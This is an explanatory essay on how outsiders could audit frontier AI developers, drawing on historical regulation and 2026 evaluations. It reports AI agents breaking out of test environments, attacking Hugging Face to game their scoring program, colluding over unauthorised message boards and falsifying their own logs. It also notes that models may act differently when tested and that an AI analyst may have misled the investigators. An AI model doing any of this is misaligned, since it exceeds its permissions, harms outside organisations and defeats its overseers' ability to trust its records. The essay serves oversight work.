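For traceable incidents, the most useful record is a log that includes near misses. If an agent tries to delete a customer's files and a permission check stops it, nobody is harmed, but the company learns that only one barrier prevented the deletion. Near misses should also be more common than accidents, so they reveal a pattern sooner. However, a log may be long just because the company reports honestly. An auditor should therefore test whether the log is complete before drawing any conclusion from its length, for instance by checking how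 many of 50 serious complaints to customer support appear in it.

Misuse is the harm most like acid gas. Someone who loses $200 to a scam message can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. The developer can at least examine its own model's output. The invented developer described earlier promised that its filter would stop at least 95% of dangerous requests in a test. Like the 95% limit on acid gas, that figure is weak because nobody knows the real total, which here is the number of dangerous requests users send. The developer knows only what share of its own test requests the filter stopped, and it could raise that share by writing easier ones.

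An auditor could instead take a random sample of the answers that reached users and estimate how many per million were harmful, which would be the equivalent of sampling from the flue. An automatic sampler that stored the answers where the developer's staff could not alter them would do the job of Fletcher's sealed device. The samples would contain private conversations, so the auditor would need to remove names and limit who could read them. The auditor should also report the total number of harmful answers, because a developer could lower its rate just by attracting more harmless traffic.

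The comparison with acid gas has limits. There is a known chemical test for hydrogen chloride, but experts may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. One answer may also do far more damage than a thousand others. And the filter can move the problem elsewhere, as the condensers did in St Helens. People whose requests it blocks may switch to a model with public weights, which they can run without a filter. An auditor of one company can't measure that, but can at least check the company's other outlets, such as the version it sells to developers and the copies its own staff use.

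Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at social effects such as addiction to AI. These are even harder to trace than fraud, because each conversation may look harmless. Auditors can probably come closest to measuring them at the source by using the developer's records of how long and how often people use the product, but those records alone can't show whether heavy use is making someone's life worse.

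Because a catastrophe may produce nothing to measure until it happens, an auditor has to examine the barriers meant to prevent it. Hired security testers can try to copy the model's weights. The auditor can count the employees who are able to run the model without its filter, and check whether an alarm goes off when one of them does so without permission. These tests can reveal a serious weakness before anyone gets hurt, but a good result doesn't prove that a disaster is unlikely.

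### How many tests would rule out a rare failure?

Suppose the invented developer improves its filter and then sends it 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter stops every one. The failure rate could still be above zero. If each request has a probability *p* of getting through, independently of the others, then the chance of no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor can ask how large *p* would have to be for such a clean result to happen only 5% of the time:

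(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%.

Passing a test of 1,000 dangerous requests puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that the service lets through. The true rate might be much lower, but the test can't establish that. A service that received a million dangerous requests a year could let through as many as 3,000 and still pass.

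To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. If an expert took five minutes to judge each answer, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. With one failure, the auditor would need about 4.7 million trials. Software could grade the answers much faster, but it would make mistakes. If it missed half of the dangerous answers at random, the upper bound would double.

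Even three million trials would be enough only if they were independent and resembled real use, and both assumptions are doubtful. Test requests are often reworded versions of one another. Suppose the developer's 1,000 requests consist of 20 basic requests, each worded in 50 ways, and the filter treats all 50 wordings alike. The auditor then has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

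Attackers learn from each refusal, and when one of them finds a wording that works, others can copy it, so one failure makes the next more likely. If each dangerous request had an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting past the filter, about ten in every ten million would get through, at a fairly steady rate. If every failure depended on a single undiscovered wording, the filter might stop everything for years and then let thousands through in a week. The long-run average could be the same in both cases, but in the second case nothing in the years without failures would have shown that one was coming.

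Finally, developers keep changing their models and filters, and an auditor may learn little about the new version from a trial on the old one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key condition changes. This is sensible, but the count of successful trials may then have to restart from zero.

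Engineers can partly solve this problem by testing each barrier separately. Suppose a thief has to defeat three controls to copy a model's weights. If a control stops about 300 test attacks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If each control fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01³). Testing the controls separately takes about 900 trials, while testing them together would take about three million to support the same estimate.

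But this shortcut works only if the controls fail independently. If one administrator's password opens all three, and a thief steals it once in 1,000 attempts, the real risk is about 1,000 times higher than the calculated risk. An auditor may therefore learn more by searching for such shared weaknesses than by running another thousand trials of a single control.

### What should the auditor compare the results with?

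A measurement becomes an audit finding only when the auditor compares it with a standard. For widely spread harms and rare catastrophes, the main candidates are the developer's own framework, a numerical limit set by someone else, and a safety case.

The developer's own framework, the main standard in Illinois, is the easiest standard for an auditor to use. An auditor can apply it even to catastrophes that have never happened, but can determine only whether the company kept its promises, even if those promises were weak.

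When an outside body sets a numerical limit, the developer no longer controls the standard. The 95% rule for acid gas was such a limit, and the ASME boiler code later set outside rules for building boilers. With a limit on filter failures, an auditor could report with 95% confidence that the true failure rate on a specified set of requests was below 1%. Readers could compare companies, and the auditor would not need to trust anyone's opinion about what is adequate. The auditor would still have to keep the requests secret and replace them regularly, or developers could adjust their filters to pass that test.

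The Alkali Act is a useful example of how such limits tend to be chosen. Manufacturers helped draft the rules and agreed to the 95% limit before Parliament voted on it. The limit was based on what existing towers could do, not on how much acid crops could survive. Within about a year the average works was condensing almost 99%, so the limit had become lenient. A legislature could likewise base the first limits for AI on what the best current safeguards achieve, but it should plan to tighten them. Where no good number exists, it could require the best practicable means. The EU code's call for state-of-the-art evaluation is already close to this.

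A more ambitious approach is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Developers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation already write them. The developer prepares the case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers then read it. The system is assumed to be unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise.

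A safety case has four parts, which for the invented developer might look like this:

- **Objective:** the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. Buhl and colleagues use this figure as an illustration.
- **Scope:** the model is available as a chatbot with its filter on, and the case expires if the developer trains the model much further.
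- **Argument:** the model gives a novice little help with a biological weapon beyond what is available elsewhere, and the filter and account closures stop most people who try to get that help.
- **Evidence:** results from tests of the model's biological knowledge, the 1,000 filter requests, and attacks by outside specialists.

An auditor would quickly notice that a filter with a 3.8% failure rate can't by itself support a claim of one in ten million. Nearly all the confidence must come from the claims that the model adds little and that few capable people will try. If the developer has tested the first claim on only a handful of novices and has no evidence for the second, the auditor can report that. A check against the framework would miss this, because the framework need not include an explanation of why following it makes the system safe. Buhl and colleagues regard that explanation as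 essential to a safety case.

The auditor can't confirm the objective of one in ten million by observation, because by the 3/*n* rule that would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. By contrast, an inspector could check the limit on acid gas with a sample from the flue. At best, an auditor can conclude that the argument is sound, that the evidence supports each step, and that a serious search for flaws found none, and another competent auditor might disagree.

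Safety cases became common after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics say safety cases are very hard to write or review well and can give a false sense of assurance. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI, since the methods are new and nobody yet knows how to reliably demonstrate the safety of much more dangerous models.

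The audit standard should depend on the type of harm. Numerical limits suit filters and routine security controls, where an auditor can run thousands of trials or inspect every record. For catastrophes, a law could require developers to write a safety case and auditors to list the steps in its argument that lack support. For the first audits, this is more realistic than asking auditors to certify that the risk is acceptable, and regulators would still learn more from it than from a finding that the company had followed its own framework.

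## How can outsiders audit what mainly the developer understands?

Outsiders can audit a frontier developer if they can see most of what its own staff see, speak to those staff freely and have enough time to understand what they find. A few outsiders came closer to this in 2026 than before, though only on terms the companies accepted. Legal authority does not make up for a lack of technical understanding. In the 1850s, US officials put a safety device on hundreds of steamboats although it apparently did not work well, and the engineers who had to use it objected.

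### The safety guard that engineers rejected

In December 1850 the steamboat *Knoxville* blew up at a wharf in New Orleans. That same day, its engineer had turned down a pamphlet on explosions by Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, saying he understood his business. This appalled Thomas Haldeman, the captain of a boat docked nearby, who wanted a federal law requiring steamboats to carry Evans's safety guard. Bernhardt describes what happened when the government took up the device.

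The guard contained an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer that the boiler had become unsafe. It came from research in a government-funded laboratory. After the 1852 Act, the Treasury Department made it the main technical measure in its steamboat safety programme, and by 1855 hundreds of boats carried one. Officials liked it because it worked automatically, so it would protect passengers even if the engineer was careless or incompetent.

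Engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They had a selfish reason to object, since the guard took away some of their control over their machinery. But they also ran the boilers every day, and Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well. Chemists were still trying to make an accurate alloy while the Treasury was installing the guard. The engineers' opposition became public in 1859, and the guard was no longer in use by the early 1860s.

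Bernhardt argues that who counted as an expert depended on institutional power as well as technical knowledge. The officials had scientists on their side, but those scientists did not run boilers on muddy rivers. This was less of a problem for the inspectors of alkali works, because they were chemists who could measure the gas themselves.

An AI regulator could repeat the Treasury's mistake by requiring a test that looks rigorous but that engineers at every developer know is easy to pass. It should consult those engineers before it sets the requirement, and drop the requirement if it doesn't work in practice. But the engineers shouldn't make the final decision, because some of their objections will be about convenience.

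### Delegated checks and resident inspectors

When mainly the manufacturer understands a product, one option is to let its own experts do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long left much of the detailed work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the FAA as a model for AI in June 2026, but he called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties. He also called for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models.

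A good argument for delegation is that the people who designed a part usually understand it best, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to repeat their work. Flying also became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating, but the Boeing 737 MAX showed that delegation can fail.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing's engineers extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. It relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

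The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees who acted for the agency had failed to pass on concerns. The FAA officials who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

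An international panel of aviation authorities reached a similar conclusion in 2019. The FAA knew MCAS existed, but Boeing had given information about it in fragments to separate groups of officials, so it was hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. The FAA therefore could not independently judge whether Boeing's checks of MCAS were adequate. Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and barred companies from interfering with them.

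The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took the opposite approach and began stationing its own resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s. It extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its rules require operators to give inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

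Even a resident inspector can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had inspectors at the plant during the years this was happening. The agency's own review found that it had failed to put together information it already had or could have obtained.

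Resident inspection looks like a better starting point for AI than delegation. Delegation works only if somebody outside the company knows enough to notice when its employees leave something out, and few governments have such people for AI. However, nuclear inspectors watch a plant whose design changes slowly, and they can consult decades of records from similar reactors. An inspector at an AI company would have neither advantage and would probably depend more on what the staff chose to explain.

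### Four levels of assurance

A company knows far more than its auditor, so a reader needs to know how far to trust the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, so an audit at the highest level could still find that a company was dangerous. The invented developer's filter test can illustrate roughly what each level would mean.

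**AAL-1** matches the best practice of January 2026, when outside tests seldom lasted more than a few weeks. The auditor mainly studies one system and depends heavily on what the company provides. It could rerun the filter test and read the company's results, but it would have to trust that the version it tested was the one on sale and that nobody inside the company was using a copy without the filter.

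At **AAL-2**, the auditor gets more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. The auditor could compare the test logs with the release records, interview the engineers and look for unfiltered copies, which would probably take months. The auditor would still have to trust that the records were reasonably complete, since a manager who left a model off the company's inventory might well succeed in hiding it.

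An **AAL-3** audit would leave fewer assumptions untested and cover the full range of the company's systems and decisions. The auditor might collect records directly from the company's computers instead of asking staff for copies, and continue as the company changed its models. A skilful, deliberate deception could still succeed.

**AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter. For the filter, that might mean tracking the company's computing power closely enough to know that it had not trained a model in secret. The auditor would need a nearly permanent presence and could take very little on trust.

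Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and trial audits to change that. This order seems sensible, but it means that for now even a good audit will depend partly on the company's honesty. The Illinois Act does not specify a level of assurance. A legislature could at least require each report to state one, so that readers don't mistake three weeks of tests for a year of investigation.

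### What a tester can miss from outside

An outside tester who can only send requests to a model sees the product as customers see it, and would have missed the most serious known failure of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible, so a tester with a customer's access could not have sent it requests.

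Testers may not know whether they are testing the right version. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

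Deeper access fills different gaps:

| Access to | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Run the model without its filter, retrain it to find out what a thief could make it do, and study what happens inside it as it answers |
| Training records | Find out whether the company accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, or trained the model on the test questions |
| Internal models | Look for dangers that arise before release, or in models the company never releases |
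| Logs of internal use | See whether a model has already misbehaved and whether an alarm went off |
| Staff | Learn what nobody wrote down, and which files to ask for |

Two short exercises suggest that outsiders with access can find flaws quickly. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. In an exercise published that October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. The companies had presumably looked for weaknesses themselves, so the outsiders found flaws that the developers had missed.

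Access to a company's reasoning can be as useful as access to its models. METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that AI would greatly speed up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey had little value as evidence because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and people's poor judgement about such matters. Someone who saw only the final risk level could not have discovered these problems. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic invited the review and that METR still published an unfavourable verdict.

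### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, except that no law requires them and the companies choose them.

Some of the groundwork for outside audits already existed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

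In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is in the highest of three tiers of outside evaluators. An evaluator in the lowest tier studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. One in the middle tier sees more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may still require redactions.

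OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors. The main terms at the two companies differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture (its technical design); narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
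| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run; METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
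| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Only METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks much like employee access. It may come close to AAL-2, depending on how Anthropic applies the exclusions. The model's architecture can matter to safety, and CNA reports that companies and evaluators have often disagreed about information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Letting METR challenge a redaction publicly, without revealing what Anthropic removed, is a reasonable compromise because readers would at least learn that the two sides disagreed.

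OpenAI's arrangements are more like four separate research projects. Apollo's has the most thorough plan. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting the company, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo can use training data, records of flagged behaviour and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. An outsider can use checkpoints to find out when bad behaviour first appeared.

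Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Illinois audit will mainly check this, so working with these assessors may not prepare OpenAI very well for the law. Any company would be wrong to cite such a project as proof that it had kept its promises.

The restrictions on staff may do the most damage. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a legitimate use, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report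 if the only evidence is what an employee said. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three members of staff for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to answer an assessor's questions. An audit law could protect employees by letting them speak to the auditor in private and forbidding the company to punish them for it,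 much as Boeing employees who act for the FAA are now legally protected from interference.

A company can also withdraw voluntary access or never grant it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Days later, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators.

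### Six days at OpenAI

The best public record of what outsiders can do inside a frontier developer comes from an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

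OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises, from 29 to 31 July, and about 285 transcripts, each recording everything that one AI agent did and wrote. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. This made the evidence much more reliable, because the first set might have left out agents whose behaviour did not fit OpenAI's idea of the attack.

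Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 went on to join the attack. The agents were supposed to be solving cybersecurity exercises, many of which were impossible because of design mistakes, and they were looking for ways to trick the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Many joined in despite recognising that this was outside their task.

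The investigators also checked whether their evidence was complete. They tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to an agent in their transcripts. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

With more time, the investigators corrected at least one misunderstanding. They had thought that a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of the project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had put the data together. Their report would have been thinner and less accurate if they had had only the two days first planned.

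Wijk and colleagues still had less access than METR thinks a full investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues interviewed staff and had most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too, and their remit did not include investigating how the behaviour arose in training.

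The agreed scope mattered as much as the access. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The investigation also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. The report is therefore good evidence about what happened in one week of July, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI had a wider problem.

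OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry.

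The hardest limit was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days could have finished about 3.6 million tokens, or perhaps one long transcript out of some 1,300.

So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and these produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The AI analysts made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also thought the analysts often accepted excuses from the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis, and the investigators could not rule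 out that it had misled them.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. AI agents need to be kept away from their own logs, as steamboat crews were kept away from the steam register, because otherwise even an honest company could give its auditor a false record.

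### The costs of access

Giving auditors access can create new ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an auditor holding a few dozen secrets from each of several developers would be an attractive target, and might be easier to break into than the developers themselves. Keeping sensitive files on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows, reduces this risk. So does using the developer's own computers, as METR now does at Anthropic.

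Skilled auditors are also scarce. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss things in the areas they do not reach. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face investigation. Six people could still check a few important claims well, as long as they report which claims they did not check.

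Money would only partly help outside auditors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The Hugging Face investigation used about $67,000 of computing a day, so 250 working days at that rate would cost about $17 million. Most audits would need much less, since few involve more than a thousand very long transcripts. Hiring people who understand frontier models is harder, because the developers want to hire them too.

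Staff who move between auditors and developers create a dilemma. A developer's former employee knows where to look, but may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues or may hope to return. An auditor who leaves for a rival developer takes a lot of confidential knowledge with them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, and OpenAI includes such periods in its protocols. But if every auditor had to wait two years before working for a developer, some of the best candidates would never become auditors. A shorter wait, combined with a longer ban on auditing one's own former team, would deter fewer of them.

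A developer might also try to buy the auditor outright. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Finally, the tests can hurt people who have nothing to do with either party. The Hugging Face attack began as a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where Claude models got onto the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off and then entered outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests were misconfigured and that the models had breached three organisations. Steamboat inspectors had the water-pressure test, but there is no equally safe way to test whether an AI model can break into computers.

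A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities could cause more such accidents unless it also regulates the tests. Before each test, someone other than the test environment's builder should try to escape from it. Someone should also watch the test as it runs and have the power to stop it. An auditor who runs tests should have to report an escape as quickly as a developer would. If a test is too risky to repeat, the auditor can instead examine the records of the developer's own test, provided the models could not have altered them.

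## Who should choose, pay and check the auditor?

Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor, and a second team should repeat part of the auditor's work. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India. Auditors there were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit when researchers assigned them to plants, a central fund paid them, and other experts rechecked some of their measurements. Company auditing, which has a much longer history, mostly let clients keep paying their auditors and added inspectors to oversee the auditors, with more modest results.

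### The price of an honest report

An auditor can lose a client by reporting the client's failures. Suppose the invented developer pays its auditor $2 million a year, of which $400,000 is profit, and would normally keep the same auditor for another five years. The auditor has $2 million of future profit at stake. It then discovers that the developer's staff skipped the filter test before a release. If reporting this creates a 50% chance that the developer will hire someone else next year, the auditor's expected loss from reporting it is $1 million.

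A false report would cost the auditor $10 million in fines and lost business if anyone found out. But if nobody repeats the auditor's work, the truth would probably emerge only through a leak or a disaster. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected penalty is $200,000, so an auditor who earns $1 million by lying comes out $800,000 ahead.

Suppose a second team rechecks a random fifth of the auditor's findings and, if it rechecks this false one, has a four in five chance of spotting the error. The chance of discovery rises to about 18% and the expected penalty to about $1.8 million, so an honest report becomes cheaper for the auditor. Without back-checks, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to have the same effect, which is more than many auditors could pay.

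If a regulator assigned the auditor, the developer couldn't dismiss it, and the auditor would no longer lose $1 million by reporting honestly. The developer could still bribe the auditor. Back-checks raise the smallest bribe worth taking from about $200,000 to $1.8 million, but a frontier developer could afford either, since a delayed release might cost it far more. The penalty for a knowingly false report should therefore include prison or a ban from the profession, which are harder to make up for with money.

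Few auditors would make this calculation so deliberately. Most leniency is probably less conscious, such as accepting a weak explanation from a client the auditor has known for years.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of its more polluting plants. Its High Court ordered the audits after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

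Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked fairly strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

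Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the Board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

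- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

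Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants in the old system, where the auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with a second team's measurements at the same plants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
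| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles, but back-checks found that 59% did. So many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit that they must have been inventing some of them, choosing numbers that would not attract attention. The new system did not end this entirely, as the 39% in the table shows.

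Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. This matters for AI laws, which so far focus more on vetting auditors than on changing what auditors gain from a clean report. Illinois and California both have rules on conflicts of interest but let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

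Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in emissions of air and water pollutants, which makes the reduction sound broader than it was. The size of the reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

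The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often remained above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened to close the plant or had its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them, so better auditors would achieve little in Illinois if the attorney general never brought a case.

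The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked an auditor's work, it could take the higher pay without doing better work. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be hired again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, though not from a randomised comparison. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system and the existing trend.

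The experiment cost about $1,300 per plant and appears to have produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative. They also warn that the improvement might fade over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### The part that governments leave out

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in January 2015, after the High Court approved the change. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits which plant. But as of 2019 the state had not introduced on-site back-checks. 3ie reports that officials read through the audit reports instead, and suggests that the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The experiment can't show whether the system works as well without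 back-checks.

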